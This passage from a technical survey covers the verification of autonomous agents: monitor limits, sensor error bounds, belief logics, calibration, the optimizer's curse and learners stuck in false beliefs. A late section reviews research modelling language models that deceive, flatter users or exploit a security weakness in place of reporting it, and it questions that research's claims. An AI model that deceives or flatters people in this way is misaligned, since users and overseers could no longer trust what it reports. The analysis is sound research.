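Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, identify this as a general weakness. Ordinary monitoring assumes that the monitor perceives everything accurately, and treats it as passive, unable to interpret incomplete data. They propose a monitor that reasons about imperfect information and demonstrate it on a robotic system. Such a monitor can account for missing information, but it cannot recover a fact that no sensor has recorded.

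Assumptions about what will *eventually* happen cause a different problem, because a monitor can never show that they are false. The satellite proof, for example, assumes that the agent eventually believes it has arrived. However long the agent has waited, it may still arrive later. Engineers have to set a deadline, say 20 minutes, and accept that a slow but successful manoeuvre will set off an alarm.

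A monitor may also detect a failure late. In the rover simulation, the team made the mast fail to open. The monitor raised an alarm only when the rover took its next action, turning its wheels, because that was the first event the description did not allow. If the rover had kept waiting for the mast, the monitor would have received no event and so would not have raised an alarm.

### What to do after an alarm

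An alarm means that the proof no longer covers the situation, but this is not always dangerous. The original cruise-control agent passed the check with all inputs, so that result still holds if a driver accelerates in unsafe conditions. For the version that never overrides its driver, the same alarm could come just before a crash.

When an alarm occurs during testing, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) recommend in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* that developers revise their assumption, run the model checker again and return to testing. If the alarm occurs once the system is in use, they suggest handing control to a human, switching to a failsafe system, or having the system reason about whether it is still safe. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* describes a vehicle that enters a safe stop mode when its surroundings don't match the model, for example because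 another vehicle is too close.

The right response depends on whether the system can still recover. If the agent has made a recoverable mistake, such as relying on old data, *Agents as Software* (2026) recommends blocking the next action, updating the agent's information or making a new plan. If the agent can no longer recover, the paper recommends aborting, restarting or referring the problem to someone else. A rover with a stuck mast could skip its photographs and continue its patrol. A car accelerating towards another vehicle may not have time to make a new plan or wait for a human.

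An agent that has to work alone for years may need to change its own program. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) outlines a design for agents that learn new descriptions of their actions when the old ones become inaccurate, such as when a part wears out. A new description may lead the agent to choose different plans, which the earlier check may not cover. The fourth step of the method then requires verifiers to check the agent again.

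Developers can prepare for alarms by including them in the list of inputs from the beginning. The checker will then combine an alarm with every other input and can establish, for example, that the cruise-control agent tries to hand control to the driver whenever it believes there is an alarm. Developers need separate evidence for another linking assumption, that the driver is awake and takes over in time.

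## Allowing for sensor error and degrees of belief

The proof for the rescue robot assumed a sensor that is never wrong. Sensors that measure a quantity, such as altitude or distance, can't meet that condition because their readings are nearly always slightly off. Verifiers can weaken the assumption by requiring only that the error stay within a known bound, or by letting the agent hold probabilities instead of plain statements and working out how often it will be wrong.

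### Descending with a noisy altimeter

An aircraft can either climb or descend, and its pilot chooses again at the start of each short cycle. The altimeter is imperfect, but its reading is always too high by less than a known amount, the error bound. A cautious pilot descends only if

perceived altitude − largest descent in one cycle − error bound > 0

and climbs otherwise. With a perceived altitude of 5, a largest descent of 2 and an error bound of 1, the left side is 2, so the pilot may descend. The true altitude must be above 4, so the aircraft is still above 2 at the end of the cycle.

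The table shows what happens if the altimeter reads 5 but its error varies.

| Reading too high by | True altitude | Altitude after descending by 2 | Does the bound hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | yes |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | no |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | no |

In the last row the aircraft hits the ground even though the pilot followed the rule and the argument for the rule is valid, because the argument covers only flights in which the bound holds. Breaking the bound does not always cause a crash. With an error of 2.5 the aircraft survives because a reading of 5 left some height to spare. But the pilot could also descend at a reading of 3.1, and an error of 1.1 would then be enough to cause a crash.

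### One proof for beliefs and motion

Martins, Platzer and Leite (2019), in *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove a rule of this kind safe for a simplified aircraft. They were responding to three accidents, with 574 deaths in total, in which sensor failures gave the pilots false beliefs. They start from an existing logic for systems that combine control decisions with physical motion. A safety claim in that logic has the form

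start → [(control; motion)*] safe

The semicolon means "followed by", the star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The claim is therefore that if the starting condition holds, the system is safe however often it repeats a control decision followed by motion. In this older logic, a typical controller tests the *true* altitude, which no pilot has access to. Martins and colleagues add a step before the decision:

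start → [(observe; control; motion)*] safe

Altitude also has two variables. The true altitude, alt, changes only when the aircraft moves, and the perceived altitude, altₐ, changes only when the pilot observes. The pilot may consider many values of altₐ possible, and believes a statement if it is true for all of them. To descend, the pilot must believe that altₐ − T − ε is greater than 0, where T is the largest descent and ε is the error bound. If the pilot considers it possible that this quantity is zero or less, the aircraft climbs.

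The proof for a descent has five steps.

1. After observing, the pilot believes that altₐ − alt < ε, and therefore that alt > altₐ − ε.
2. Since the pilot is descending, the pilot also believes that altₐ > T + ε.
3. It follows that the pilot believes that alt > T.
4. This last belief mentions only the true altitude. In this logic, such a belief holds exactly when it is true, so the aircraft really is above T.
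5. The aircraft descends by at most T, so it stays above the ground, and the argument applies again in the next cycle.

Step 4 infers a fact from a belief, which checking a BDI agent's choices can't do by itself. It relies on the observation step, which admits only perceived altitudes that satisfy the bound. The bound is thus a linking assumption, but it is part of the model, not a separate formula, so changing it requires redoing the proof. Platzer and Martins, in *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, call such conditions on what is believed and what is true "critical to the safety argument".

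The published controller also shows that a safety proof can succeed for an unhelpful reason. Its bound limits how far the perceived altitude can be above the true one, but not how far it can be below. By the paper's definitions, the pilot then treats every lower altitude as possible after each observation, including altitudes below the ground. The pilot therefore never believes that the aircraft is high enough to descend, so the aircraft climbs forever, which satisfies the safety claim.

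Bounding the error in both directions, as the paper does elsewhere for noisy sensors, fixes the problem. The lowest altitude the pilot considers possible is then alt − ε, so the pilot descends whenever the true altitude is above T + 2ε. For a descent of 2 and a bound of 1, the true altitude must be above 4 to guarantee that the pilot descends.

Martins and colleagues point out that their example is simple enough to rewrite in the older logic, with the perceived altitude as a single ordinary number, as in the table above. They argue that such rewriting soon becomes error-prone. For example, a pilot might want to stay near a cruising altitude A, descending quickly if sure of being high enough but slowly if this is only possible. The test for being sure must allow for the worst error, so it is altₐ − T − ε > A. The test for possibility allows for the best error, so it is altₐ − T + ε > A. A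 modeller who forgets to change the sign of ε gets a different controller, and the mistake is hard to spot in the formula.

### Which beliefs a system must be able to form

Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, studies whether a system with given sensors can form beliefs that lead it to act well. In her example, a car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, but avoiding a collision has priority. The turn is safe if the oncoming car is fast, because it will have passed in time, but if it is slow, the first car has to drive straight on. The first car can detect the other's colour but not its speed, and in this example red cars are fast and blue cars are slow.

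| Fault | Effect on the car's beliefs | Result if it acts on them |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor swaps red and blue at a distance | Wrong at first, corrected one move later | Succeeds, because it need not decide about the turn until after that move |
| The sensor always swaps red and blue | Always wrong about the other car | Turns in front of slow cars and passes up safe turns |
| The car does not know which of two squares it started on | Two possible situations that call for different actions | Cannot pick an action |

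A car with permanently swapped colours can still behave perfectly if it does the opposite of what its beliefs recommend. It turns whenever it believes the other car is slow, expecting a crash, but avoids one because the other car is actually fast. This car would pass a test that looked only at outcomes but fail a check of its choices against its beliefs. Rakow does not count it as deciding for itself, because her definition requires a system to choose actions that are best in every situation it considers possible, and also to do as well as any strategy that uses the same observations.

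In the third case, an engineer who knew the starting square could program a rule that works. The car would turn after one move if it had formed a particular belief at the start, and otherwise drive straight on. It would use the belief only as a signal, without reasoning from the belief's content about what to do. Rakow calls such a system automatic, not autonomous, because the engineer made the decision in advance.

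She proves that an algorithm can determine whether a suitable way of forming beliefs exists and, if so, construct one. For each belief the designers allow, the algorithm works out which actions that belief would justify. It then removes from the model of the world every action that no permitted belief could justify there, and searches for a strategy that achieves the goals with the remaining actions. Finally, it assigns each series of observations a belief that justifies the strategy's next action.

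This procedure looks for beliefs that produce the right action, whether or not they are true. For the car with swapped colours, it could produce a rule that treats perceived red as blue, unless the designers had built in trust in the sensor. It could also assign a false belief that happens to lead to the same action as the true one. Such a belief is harmless in the world the designers modelled but may be harmful outside it, and Rakow leaves the gap between model and reality to later stages of design. Her method treats other road users as opponents and requires success whatever they do.

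A designer can also use this approach to decide what a system needs to know. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, counts a combination of observations, knowledge and possible beliefs as relevant if removing any part of it would make the system perform worse. A car at a pedestrian crossing must know whether people want to cross, but not the colour of their shirts. The size of the group matters only if the car also has the goal of saving time, because a large group might make a detour worthwhile.

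### Programs that test probabilities

A proof that assumes an error bound requires every reading to stay within it. If an altimeter stays within its bound in 99.9% of readings and the pilot reads it once a second, an hour of flight contains 3,600 readings and, on average, 3.6 violations. Most of these may do no harm, but the proof does not cover any of them. For such a sensor, it is more realistic to reason about how likely each error is.

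In a belief program, any action or sensor reading can be noisy, and every test refers to the agent's probabilities, for example "if the robot is less than 90% sure, look again". Liu and Lakemeyer study how to verify these programs in *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022). Their example is a robot on a line that looks for coffee at position 2. It starts at position 0 but believes it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. When it tries to move one step east, it succeeds half the time and otherwise stays where it is, and can't tell which happened. It then checks for coffee with its sensor. The program repeats this until the robot is certain it is at position 2, taking more readings whenever it is too unsure of its position to move.

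The sensor reports coffee 80% of the time at position 2, 10% of the time at positions 1 and 3, and never elsewhere, but the robot believes the sensor is perfect. The table shows the robot's probabilities after one attempted move and one positive reading. The last column, calculated with Bayes' rule, gives the probabilities it should have if it knew the sensor's true error rates.

| Position | At the start | After the move | After the reading, if it trusts the sensor | After the reading, with the true error rates |
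|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 |

Liu and Lakemeyer consider the property that, with a probability of at least 0.05, the robot becomes certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee. If the robot starts at position 0, the probability is exactly 0.05, because the robot moves to position 1 half the time and the sensor gives a false report there one time in ten. In every run where the robot becomes certain within two steps, it is wrong, because it is at position 1 and the coffee is at position 2.

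These properties combine facts about the world with facts about the agent. The 0.05 is a real frequency that depends on the actual sensor, but it measures how often the robot holds a certain belief. Liu and Lakemeyer's property language can refer only to the robot's beliefs, so a verifier can't use it to check how often the robot actually reaches the coffee.

The table also shows why a program should not wait for certainty. If the robot knew its sensor's true error rates, it could never rule out position 1, because it might have stayed there and any reading is possible there. It would never be certain that it had reached the coffee, so the program would never stop. A sensible programmer would set the threshold below 100% and would have to decide how much error to accept.

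The verification problem for belief programs is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Liu and Lakemeyer prove this by making a belief program imitate a probabilistic automaton, a machine that changes state at random as it reads letters. No algorithm can always tell whether some series of letters brings such a machine to an accepting state with at least a given probability. The problem remains undecidable even if the effects of actions never depend on the situation. It is also undecidable for some programs without sensors.

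The problem becomes decidable for properties that limit the number of steps, such as "within two steps", and do not put one statement about probability inside another. Only finitely many sequences of actions fit within the limit. There may be infinitely many starting situations, but the method sorts them into finitely many groups that behave alike. In the full description of the coffee example, the robot may start at 0 or anywhere to the left, which gives three groups: position 0, position −1 and everything further left. The robot can become certain within two steps only from position 0, so the property fails for the program as a whole. Requirements for a belief program should therefore include deadlines, as requirements for monitors do.

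### How likely a BDI agent is to succeed

BDI agents usually don't attach probabilities to their beliefs, but their actions can still fail at random. In *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues calculate how likely such an agent is to succeed. They translate its program into a Markov decision process, a model that lists the agent's possible situations, the choices open to it in each, and the probability of each result. A probabilistic model checker then finds the highest and lowest probability of success over all the ways of making those choices.

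In one example, a robot has to wrap two products and move them to storage before their deadlines. Wrapping and moving each fail 10% of the time with an expensive bag and 30% of the time with a cheap one. The robot can use a cheap bag only if it wraps the product early enough.

| What the team calculated | Probability that both products arrive safely |
|---|---|
| Worst choices | 0 |
| Best choices | 0.6561 |
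| Best choices with two cheap bags | 0 |
| Best choices with at least one cheap bag | 0.3969 |

The highest probability of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66, because four steps have to succeed. The model checker also produces the strategy that achieves it: the robot wraps the more urgent product first, then the other, and moves them only when it has wrapped both. Using one cheap bag lowers the probability to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9. With the worst choices it is zero, which is more alarming, because a robot with the same plans can miss its deadlines just by acting in a bad order. The claim that this agent can succeed with probability 0.66 therefore means little unless someone has also fixed the order in which it acts.

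The result also depends on the failure rates the designers supplied. If each step with an expensive bag really failed 20% of the time, the probability with two such bags would be about 0.41. Archibald and colleagues recalculated their results for failure rates from 0 to 1, so a customer can see how much the results depend on these rates.

All the probabilities in this example describe the outcomes of actions. Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu add uncertain beliefs in a later article, *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (2025). They give each possible belief one score for the evidence in its favour and another for the evidence against it. The agent holds the belief if the score in favour is higher, rejects it if the score against is higher, and does neither if they are equal. Their example is a robot submarine that inspects a pipeline on the seabed. It sees more of the pipeline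 from far above, but less accurately, and weeds are more likely to foul its thrusters close to the seabed.

Such scores can order beliefs by strength, but they are not probabilities. A belief with scores of 3 to 2 passes the same test as one with 100 to 0, and neither pair shows how often beliefs with those scores are true. Archibald and colleagues also assume that beliefs are independent, which would mislead the robot whose two brakes freeze together.

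### Confidence and the frequency of harm

When an agent acts on probabilities, how sure it is can differ from how often it is right. A verifier might prove, for example, that a delivery robot crosses a road only if it is at least 99% sure that the road is clear. This choice claim is about how confident the robot must be before it crosses. It does not imply that the road is clear in 99% of crossings.

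That step requires calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Suppose the robot is exactly 99% sure that the road is clear each time it crosses. If it is well calibrated, the road is not clear in 1% of crossings, or 100 out of 10,000. If the road is actually clear only 95% of the time, that happens in 500 crossings. The program, the threshold and the proof are the same in both cases. The coffee robot is an extreme example of poor calibration, since it is 100% sure after its first positive reading and, within two steps, always wrong.

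The frequency of harm also depends on how often an error leads to harm. If one in ten crossings made when the road is not clear ends in a collision, the calibrated robot has 10 collisions in 10,000 crossings and the overconfident one has 50. A developer who wants fewer than 10 collisions must improve the robot's calibration, raise its threshold or make its errors less dangerous, for example by making it cross more slowly. Raising the threshold helps only if the robot makes fewer errors when it assigns higher probabilities.

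An agent can be well calibrated but poorly informed. If 98% of roads are clear when the robot reaches them, a robot with no sensors that always assigns a 98% probability to the road being clear is perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 99% it never crosses, and with a threshold of 95% it always crosses, even when a lorry is coming.

High thresholds also take many trials to test. If the robot crosses 300 times without an error, that is reasonable evidence that its error rate is below 1%, because a robot with a 1% rate would have only about a 5% chance of doing so. Equally strong evidence for a rate below 0.01% requires about 30,000 crossings without error, under conditions like those in which the robot will work.

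### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

Even estimates that are right on average can mislead an agent that uses them to choose. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain why in *The Optimizer's Curse*. An agent might be choosing among ten plans that all have a true value of 0. It estimates each value separately, and its estimates are unbiased, too high as often as too low, with a typical error (the standard error) of 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the most favourable error, so on average the chosen plan looks about 1.54 better than it is.

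The overestimate grows with the number of plans, assuming that the errors follow the usual bell curve.

| Number of equally good plans | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

All the plans here are equally good, so the agent's regret is zero. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on experiments that compare several versions of a treatment, draws the same distinction between regret and the curse. Regret depends only on the options' true results, whereas the curse concerns the gap between the selected option's estimated and true values.

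The gap becomes dangerous when the agent can also decline to act. If it acts only when a plan's estimated value is above 1, a single worthless plan passes about 16% of the time. With ten worthless plans to choose from, at least one passes about 82% of the time, so the same threshold offers very little protection.

A similar effect occurs with only one option. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) concerns language-model systems that try out changes and keep those that measure well. Suppose a change makes the system worse by 1, and the measurement is unbiased with a standard error of 1. If the system accepts the change only when it measures as an improvement, the accepted measurements are too favourable by about 1.53 on average, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about 0.5. The similarity between 1.53 and 1.54 is a coincidence.

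The curse is weaker when the plans' true values differ, because a plan that is much better than the others is usually chosen for that reason. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the article's simulated figures for such cases after finding an error in their model, but this pattern remained.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which move each one towards the average for such plans. If the plans' true values vary about as much as the errors do, the agent should halve each estimate's distance from the average, so an estimate 2 above average becomes 1 above. If all the plans are equally good, the adjustment removes any apparent advantage. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by someone who co-wrote a similar article a year after Smith and Winkler's, notes that both articles used this kind of analysis. The adjustment relies on the agent's belief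 about how much the plans' true values vary, which may also be false.

A verifier therefore needs to test calibration on the plans the agent chooses, because testing it on all the plans the agent evaluates can give a false pass. Suppose a robot has ten routes to choose from each day, half its days are easy and half are hard, and it always takes a route it rates as 99% safe.

| | Easy day | Hard day |
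|---|---|---|
| Routes it rates as 99% safe | all 10 | 1 |
| True safety of those routes | 99.9% | 90% |

Over one easy day and one hard day, the robot rates 11 routes as 99% safe, and their average safety is exactly 99%, so by that test it is perfectly calibrated. But it takes only one route a day, so half of its journeys are on hard days. As a result, it has an accident on about 5% of all its journeys, although it was 99% sure of every route.

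A team can test the chosen plans by running the agent in realistic conditions, recording the probability it gives each plan it selects, and comparing these probabilities with what happens. The team should look at easy and hard conditions separately, because an average over both can hide a high accident rate in the hard ones. It should also repeat the test whenever the planner changes, because a planner that offers 100 plans instead of ten can make the chosen plan's estimate less reliable even if each estimate is as accurate as before.

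## Checking whether learning will correct false beliefs

Building an agent that learns may let developers avoid some of this testing, but only in settings where learning corrects the agent's false beliefs. In those settings, the agent updates its beliefs as evidence arrives, and the plan it believes best gradually becomes the objectively best plan. In others, false beliefs can persist because the agent's own choices affect what evidence it gets, or because the agent cannot represent the truth at all.

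### Options that the agent never tries

Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, with a loss of 10 per trip, or route B, which crosses a bridge. Route B has a loss of 6 if the bridge holds and 1,000 if it collapses. The bridge is sound, but the robot believes there is a 90% chance that it will collapse. The robot therefore expects a loss of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 6, or about 901, on route B, so it takes route A. On every trip it learns more about route A but nothing about the bridge, so after 1,000 trips its belief about the bridge is unchanged and its total regret is 4,000.

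A robot that plans ahead might consider crossing once to find out. By its beliefs, that crossing would cost about 891 more than a trip on route A, with only a 10% chance of saving 4 on each later trip. The robot would need more than 2,200 later trips to make the attempt worthwhile. If it expects fewer, the best plan given its beliefs is never to try route B, and a verifier who checks that choice will correctly pass it.

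The opposite mistake is easier to correct, because a robot that wrongly believes a rotten bridge is sound will cross it and discover the error. Experience therefore tends to correct overly optimistic beliefs, sometimes through an accident, but it may never correct overly pessimistic ones.

Economists call the robot's situation a self-confirming equilibrium, meaning that its choices are best given its beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) point out in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that an agent can reach such an equilibrium even with a correct model of its situation, because it gets no data about the options it avoids.

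### A prior that prevents exploration

The robot considered only two possibilities for the bridge, but an agent that considers far more can have the same problem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined earlier. Before it has any evidence, AIXI assigns some probability to every computable environment. These starting probabilities are called its prior. AIXI updates them by Bayes' rule and picks the actions with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it is a good test of whether learning corrects false beliefs, because if the true environment is computable, it is among AIXI's hypotheses from the beginning.

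The theorem concerns policies, which are rules that give an action for every possible history. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that later rewards count for less, so that their total weight is finite. For any computable policy π and any ε above zero, there is a prior that gives every computable environment nonzero probability but favors π. Under this prior, π's next action is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed π so far and π's expected future reward, by an ordinary prior of the same kind, is above ε.

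To prove this, Leike and Hutter add one hypothesis to the ordinary prior. In this "hell" environment, everything happens as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π, but after a single departure from π the reward is zero forever. The new prior gives hell a weight of ½ and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, so their shares of the total are

hell: 1/(1 + ε)

ordinary prior: ε/(1 + ε)

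If ε is 0.05, hell has a share of about 95%. The agent therefore expects at most 0.048 from leaving π, because it would earn nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise. It expects more than 0.05 from following π, so it follows π. While it does, it would observe the same things under both hypotheses, so no observation can change their shares. For example, if π is "always take route A" and has an expected reward of 0.06, the agent will keep taking route A even if route B would earn 1 forever.

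Leike and Hutter also give an example in which the agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A bad prior can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only a third of the digits correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour correctly. A tester who compared its predicted rewards with the rewards it received would find the predictions well calibrated and could miss the problem.

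This greatly weakens "optimal" as a guarantee, because for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some prior makes that policy as close to optimal as we like. Leike and Hutter show that a weaker guarantee, Pareto optimality, is no better. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Among all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any rival there is an environment that rewards the original policy and gives the rival less reward at the point where they first differ.

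The theorem proves that bad priors exist, but it doesn't show that anyone's agent has one. Leike and Hutter describe the priors they construct as unnatural, though they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. They also note that in certain environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent that keeps caring about the distant future does eventually act optimally. But they say the problem affects Bayesian learners generally, not just AIXI, if their priors can be weighted in any way. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the agent's own mixture of hypotheses. A developer who reports that a learner is "Bayes-optimal" is making a choice claim, and the practical value of that claim depends on the prior.

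### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The delivery robot and AIXI both gave the truth some probability. A learner with a misspecified model does not, because its set of hypotheses leaves the truth out. Esponda and Pouzo's chapter illustrates this with a fair coin and a learner that considers only four possible probabilities of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A standard measure of how badly a hypothesis θ fits a coin whose true probability is p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

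D(p, θ) = p × log(p/θ) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − θ))

| Hypothesis | Misfit when the true probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 |

As the tosses accumulate, the learner becomes almost certain that the probability is 0.6, the least bad of its hypotheses. More data make it more confident but no more accurate. If it considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally badly, it swings forever between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other.

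A coin lands the same way whatever the learner believes. When the learner also acts, its actions affect the data, and the data affect which hypothesis fits best. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, describe where this loop can come to rest. Let σ(a) be the share of the time that the agent takes action a, q(y | a) the true probability of result y after that action, and q_θ(y | a) the probability according to hypothesis θ. The misfit of θ for one action, summed over all results y, is

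K(θ, a) = Σ q(y | a) × log[q(y | a) / q_θ(y | a)]

Its total misfit is the average over the actions that the agent takes:

M(θ) = Σ σ(a) × K(θ, a)

The shares σ are a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

- The belief gives probability only to hypotheses with the lowest M.
- Every action that the agent takes has the highest expected payoff by that belief.

The chapter's example of an overconfident worker shows how the loop works. Her average output is (ability + effort) × return, where the return is how much each unit of ability or effort produces. Suppose her ability and the return are both 1, but she is certain that her ability is 2, so she learns only about the return. If her payoff is her output minus half the square of her effort, the effort that seems best to her equals what she believes the return to be. The objectively best effort is 1, because the true return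 is 1. The table assumes that she works at each effort level long enough to learn her average output there, then adjusts.

| Effort | Average output | Return she infers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.667 |
| 0.667 | 1.667 | 1.667/2.667 = 0.625 |
| 0.625 | 1.625 | 1.625/2.625 = 0.619 |
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.618/2.618 = 0.618 |

Her output is lower than someone with an ability of 2 should achieve, so she concludes that the return on effort is low and works less. She stops cutting back when her effort reaches 0.618. At that point she expects an average output of 1.618, which is what she gets, and her beliefs justify her effort. Her beliefs about her ability and the return are both false, but she cannot tell this from her daily results.

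The main result of Esponda and Pouzo's 2016 article is that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may not converge. In another of their examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the lower price and 2 at the higher, so the seller earns an average of 68 by charging 2 and 20 by charging 10. The seller correctly assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but considers only a range of lines that excludes the true one. After charging 2 for a long time, the seller expects a price of 10 to earn 100, and switches. After charging 10 for a long time, the seller expects a price of 2 to earn more, and switches back. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges the wrong price once in every 36 periods. The seller never learns the true line, despite continuing to try both prices, unlike the delivery robot.

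In these examples, the agent faces the same decision repeatedly. *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) applies the same approach to an agent whose actions also change the situations it faces later.

### Deception and false beliefs about risk

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this theory to explain why language models flatter users, state falsehoods confidently and deceive. In their model of deception, an agent chooses between an honest action and a deceptive one. Honesty earns V_H. Deception earns V_S if it succeeds and V_F if someone detects it, where V_S is greater than V_H and V_H is greater than V_F. If θ is the believed probability of detection, deception looks better when (1 − θ)V_S + θV_F is greater than V_H. The two options are equally good at the critical probability

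p_critical = (V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F)

In their experiments, the agent gets 100 for success, 10 for honesty and −100 for detection, so the critical probability is 90/200, or 0.45. The agent can hold only beliefs within a fixed range. If it deceives often, its belief moves to the point in that range closest to the true risk. If it never deceives, it gets no data, and any belief in the range can persist. The table uses the three ranges from the experiments and a true risk of 0.8, at which honesty is objectively best.

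| Agent | Beliefs it can hold | Belief after deceiving often | Behaviour in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | Deception is the only equilibrium |
| Conflicted | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.6 | Honesty is an equilibrium and deception is not |
| Pessimistic | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 | Honesty is the only equilibrium |

All three agents have false beliefs, but only the overconfident one is stuck with the wrong choice. It expects to earn 80 from each deception but loses 60. Only its case requires the true risk to lie outside the range. If the true risk were 0.5, for example, the conflicted agent could learn it exactly.

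Xu and colleagues say that deception can also persist in the conflicted agent, because some belief in its range would justify deceiving. Their theorem doesn't prove this. It rules out some long-run behaviour but does not show that the remaining behaviour will occur. A conflicted agent that remembered everything and kept deceiving would learn that the risk is above 0.45 and stop.

To test the model, the team gave six language models a repeated choice between exploiting a security weakness and reporting it. The language models were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. The team set the true risk of detection at 11 levels from 0 to 1 and ran each condition ten times for 50 steps, showing the language model its last ten choices and their results. A written instruction created each type of agent. The overconfident agent exploited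 the weakness nearly 100% of the time, even when detection was certain, and the pessimistic agent almost never exploited it, even at zero risk. The conflicted agent exploited it less often as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely when the risk was above 0.45.

These results match the three cases, but the instructions explain much of the match. The overconfident agent's instructions described it as a hacker who believes the risk is below 10% and will "rarely update this belief, even after failures". A model that simply followed these instructions would produce the same result. The pessimistic agent's instructions made safety its highest priority, which changes its goal as well as its belief. The conflicted agent could see only ten steps back, so after ten honest choices it had no record of ever being detected.

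A second experiment is more informative because its instructions did not tell the model what to believe. Users made false statements, and the model could agree or correct them. In the underlying theory, the agent wrongly assumes that if agreeing earns a reward with probability θ, correcting earns one with probability 1 − θ. Suppose agreeing really earns a reward 60% of the time and correcting 80%. An agent that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6, infers that correcting would work only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects learns that θ is 0.2 and keeps correcting. Both are Berk–Nash equilibria. If each action earns a reward less than half the time, neither is an equilibrium, and the agent switches back and forth.

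The team did ten runs of 50 steps at each point on a ten-by-ten grid of reward probabilities. As predicted, the models agreed with false statements least when correcting usually earned a reward and agreeing usually did not. They switched actions most often when both rewards were rare, and their behaviour varied widely between runs when both were common. But an agent that repeated an action after a reward and changed it after a failure would also switch often when rewards were rare, without any belief about how the two rewards were related.

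Xu and colleagues call these failures "structural necessities". This is correct for the overconfident agent in their model, because no evidence can give it a belief that would stop it from deceiving. But the result depends on the range of beliefs they assumed, and it doesn't hold in their own pessimistic case. Applying it to a real language model would require showing that the model has such a range of beliefs. Behaviour that fits the theory doesn't show this, since different beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour. The experiments changed only the text that each model could see, without training it, so they don't show that training would fail to correct the problem.

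### Remedies and their limits

The obvious way to correct a false belief about an untried option is to make the agent try it. Leike and Hutter describe an agent, BayesExp, that adds exploration to Bayesian learning. In every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best achievable value eventually falls to zero. But they warn that it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap. Once a robot is stuck at the bottom of a pit, no plan is better than any other, so its shortfall from then on is zero.

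Someone else can sometimes supply the missing evidence more safely. If an engineer can inspect the delivery robot's bridge at a cost of 20, the inspection recovers that cost after five trips. Even under the robot's pessimistic beliefs, the inspection is worthwhile if the robot expects to make more than 50 trips. A simulator is another option, but it is also a model and may contain the same mistake about the bridge.

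If the model is misspecified, exploration is not enough to correct false beliefs. Suppose the overconfident worker spends half her time at an effort of 2, where her average output is 3. The return that best fits all her results is now 0.71, closer to the true value of 1 but still wrong, because she can't doubt her ability.

She could learn the truth if she also treated her ability as unknown, but she would then have to vary her effort, because her output at any one effort level fits many combinations of ability and return. A wider set of hypotheses can therefore require more exploration. It also needs a suitable prior. Esponda and Pouzo explain in their chapter that when the set is very large, a prior can cover it in one sense and still give zero probability to the hypotheses closest to the truth, and updating can't raise that probability. For example, AIXI's set contains every computable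 environment, but AIXI can still fail if its prior is bad.

Another remedy is to test whether the model itself is wrong. The agents in Esponda and Pouzo's theory never do this, because they only compare the hypotheses they already have. An outside tester could easily detect the error in the coin example. In 1,000 tosses, a learner that is sure of 0.6 expects about 600 heads and gets about 500, a difference of more than six standard deviations. The worker would pass the same test at her usual effort, because her predictions there are exactly right. To detect her error, the tester would need results from other levels of effort. For the delivery robot, the tester would need evidence about the bridge. Even when a model fails the test, the failure does not show which hypothesis is missing.

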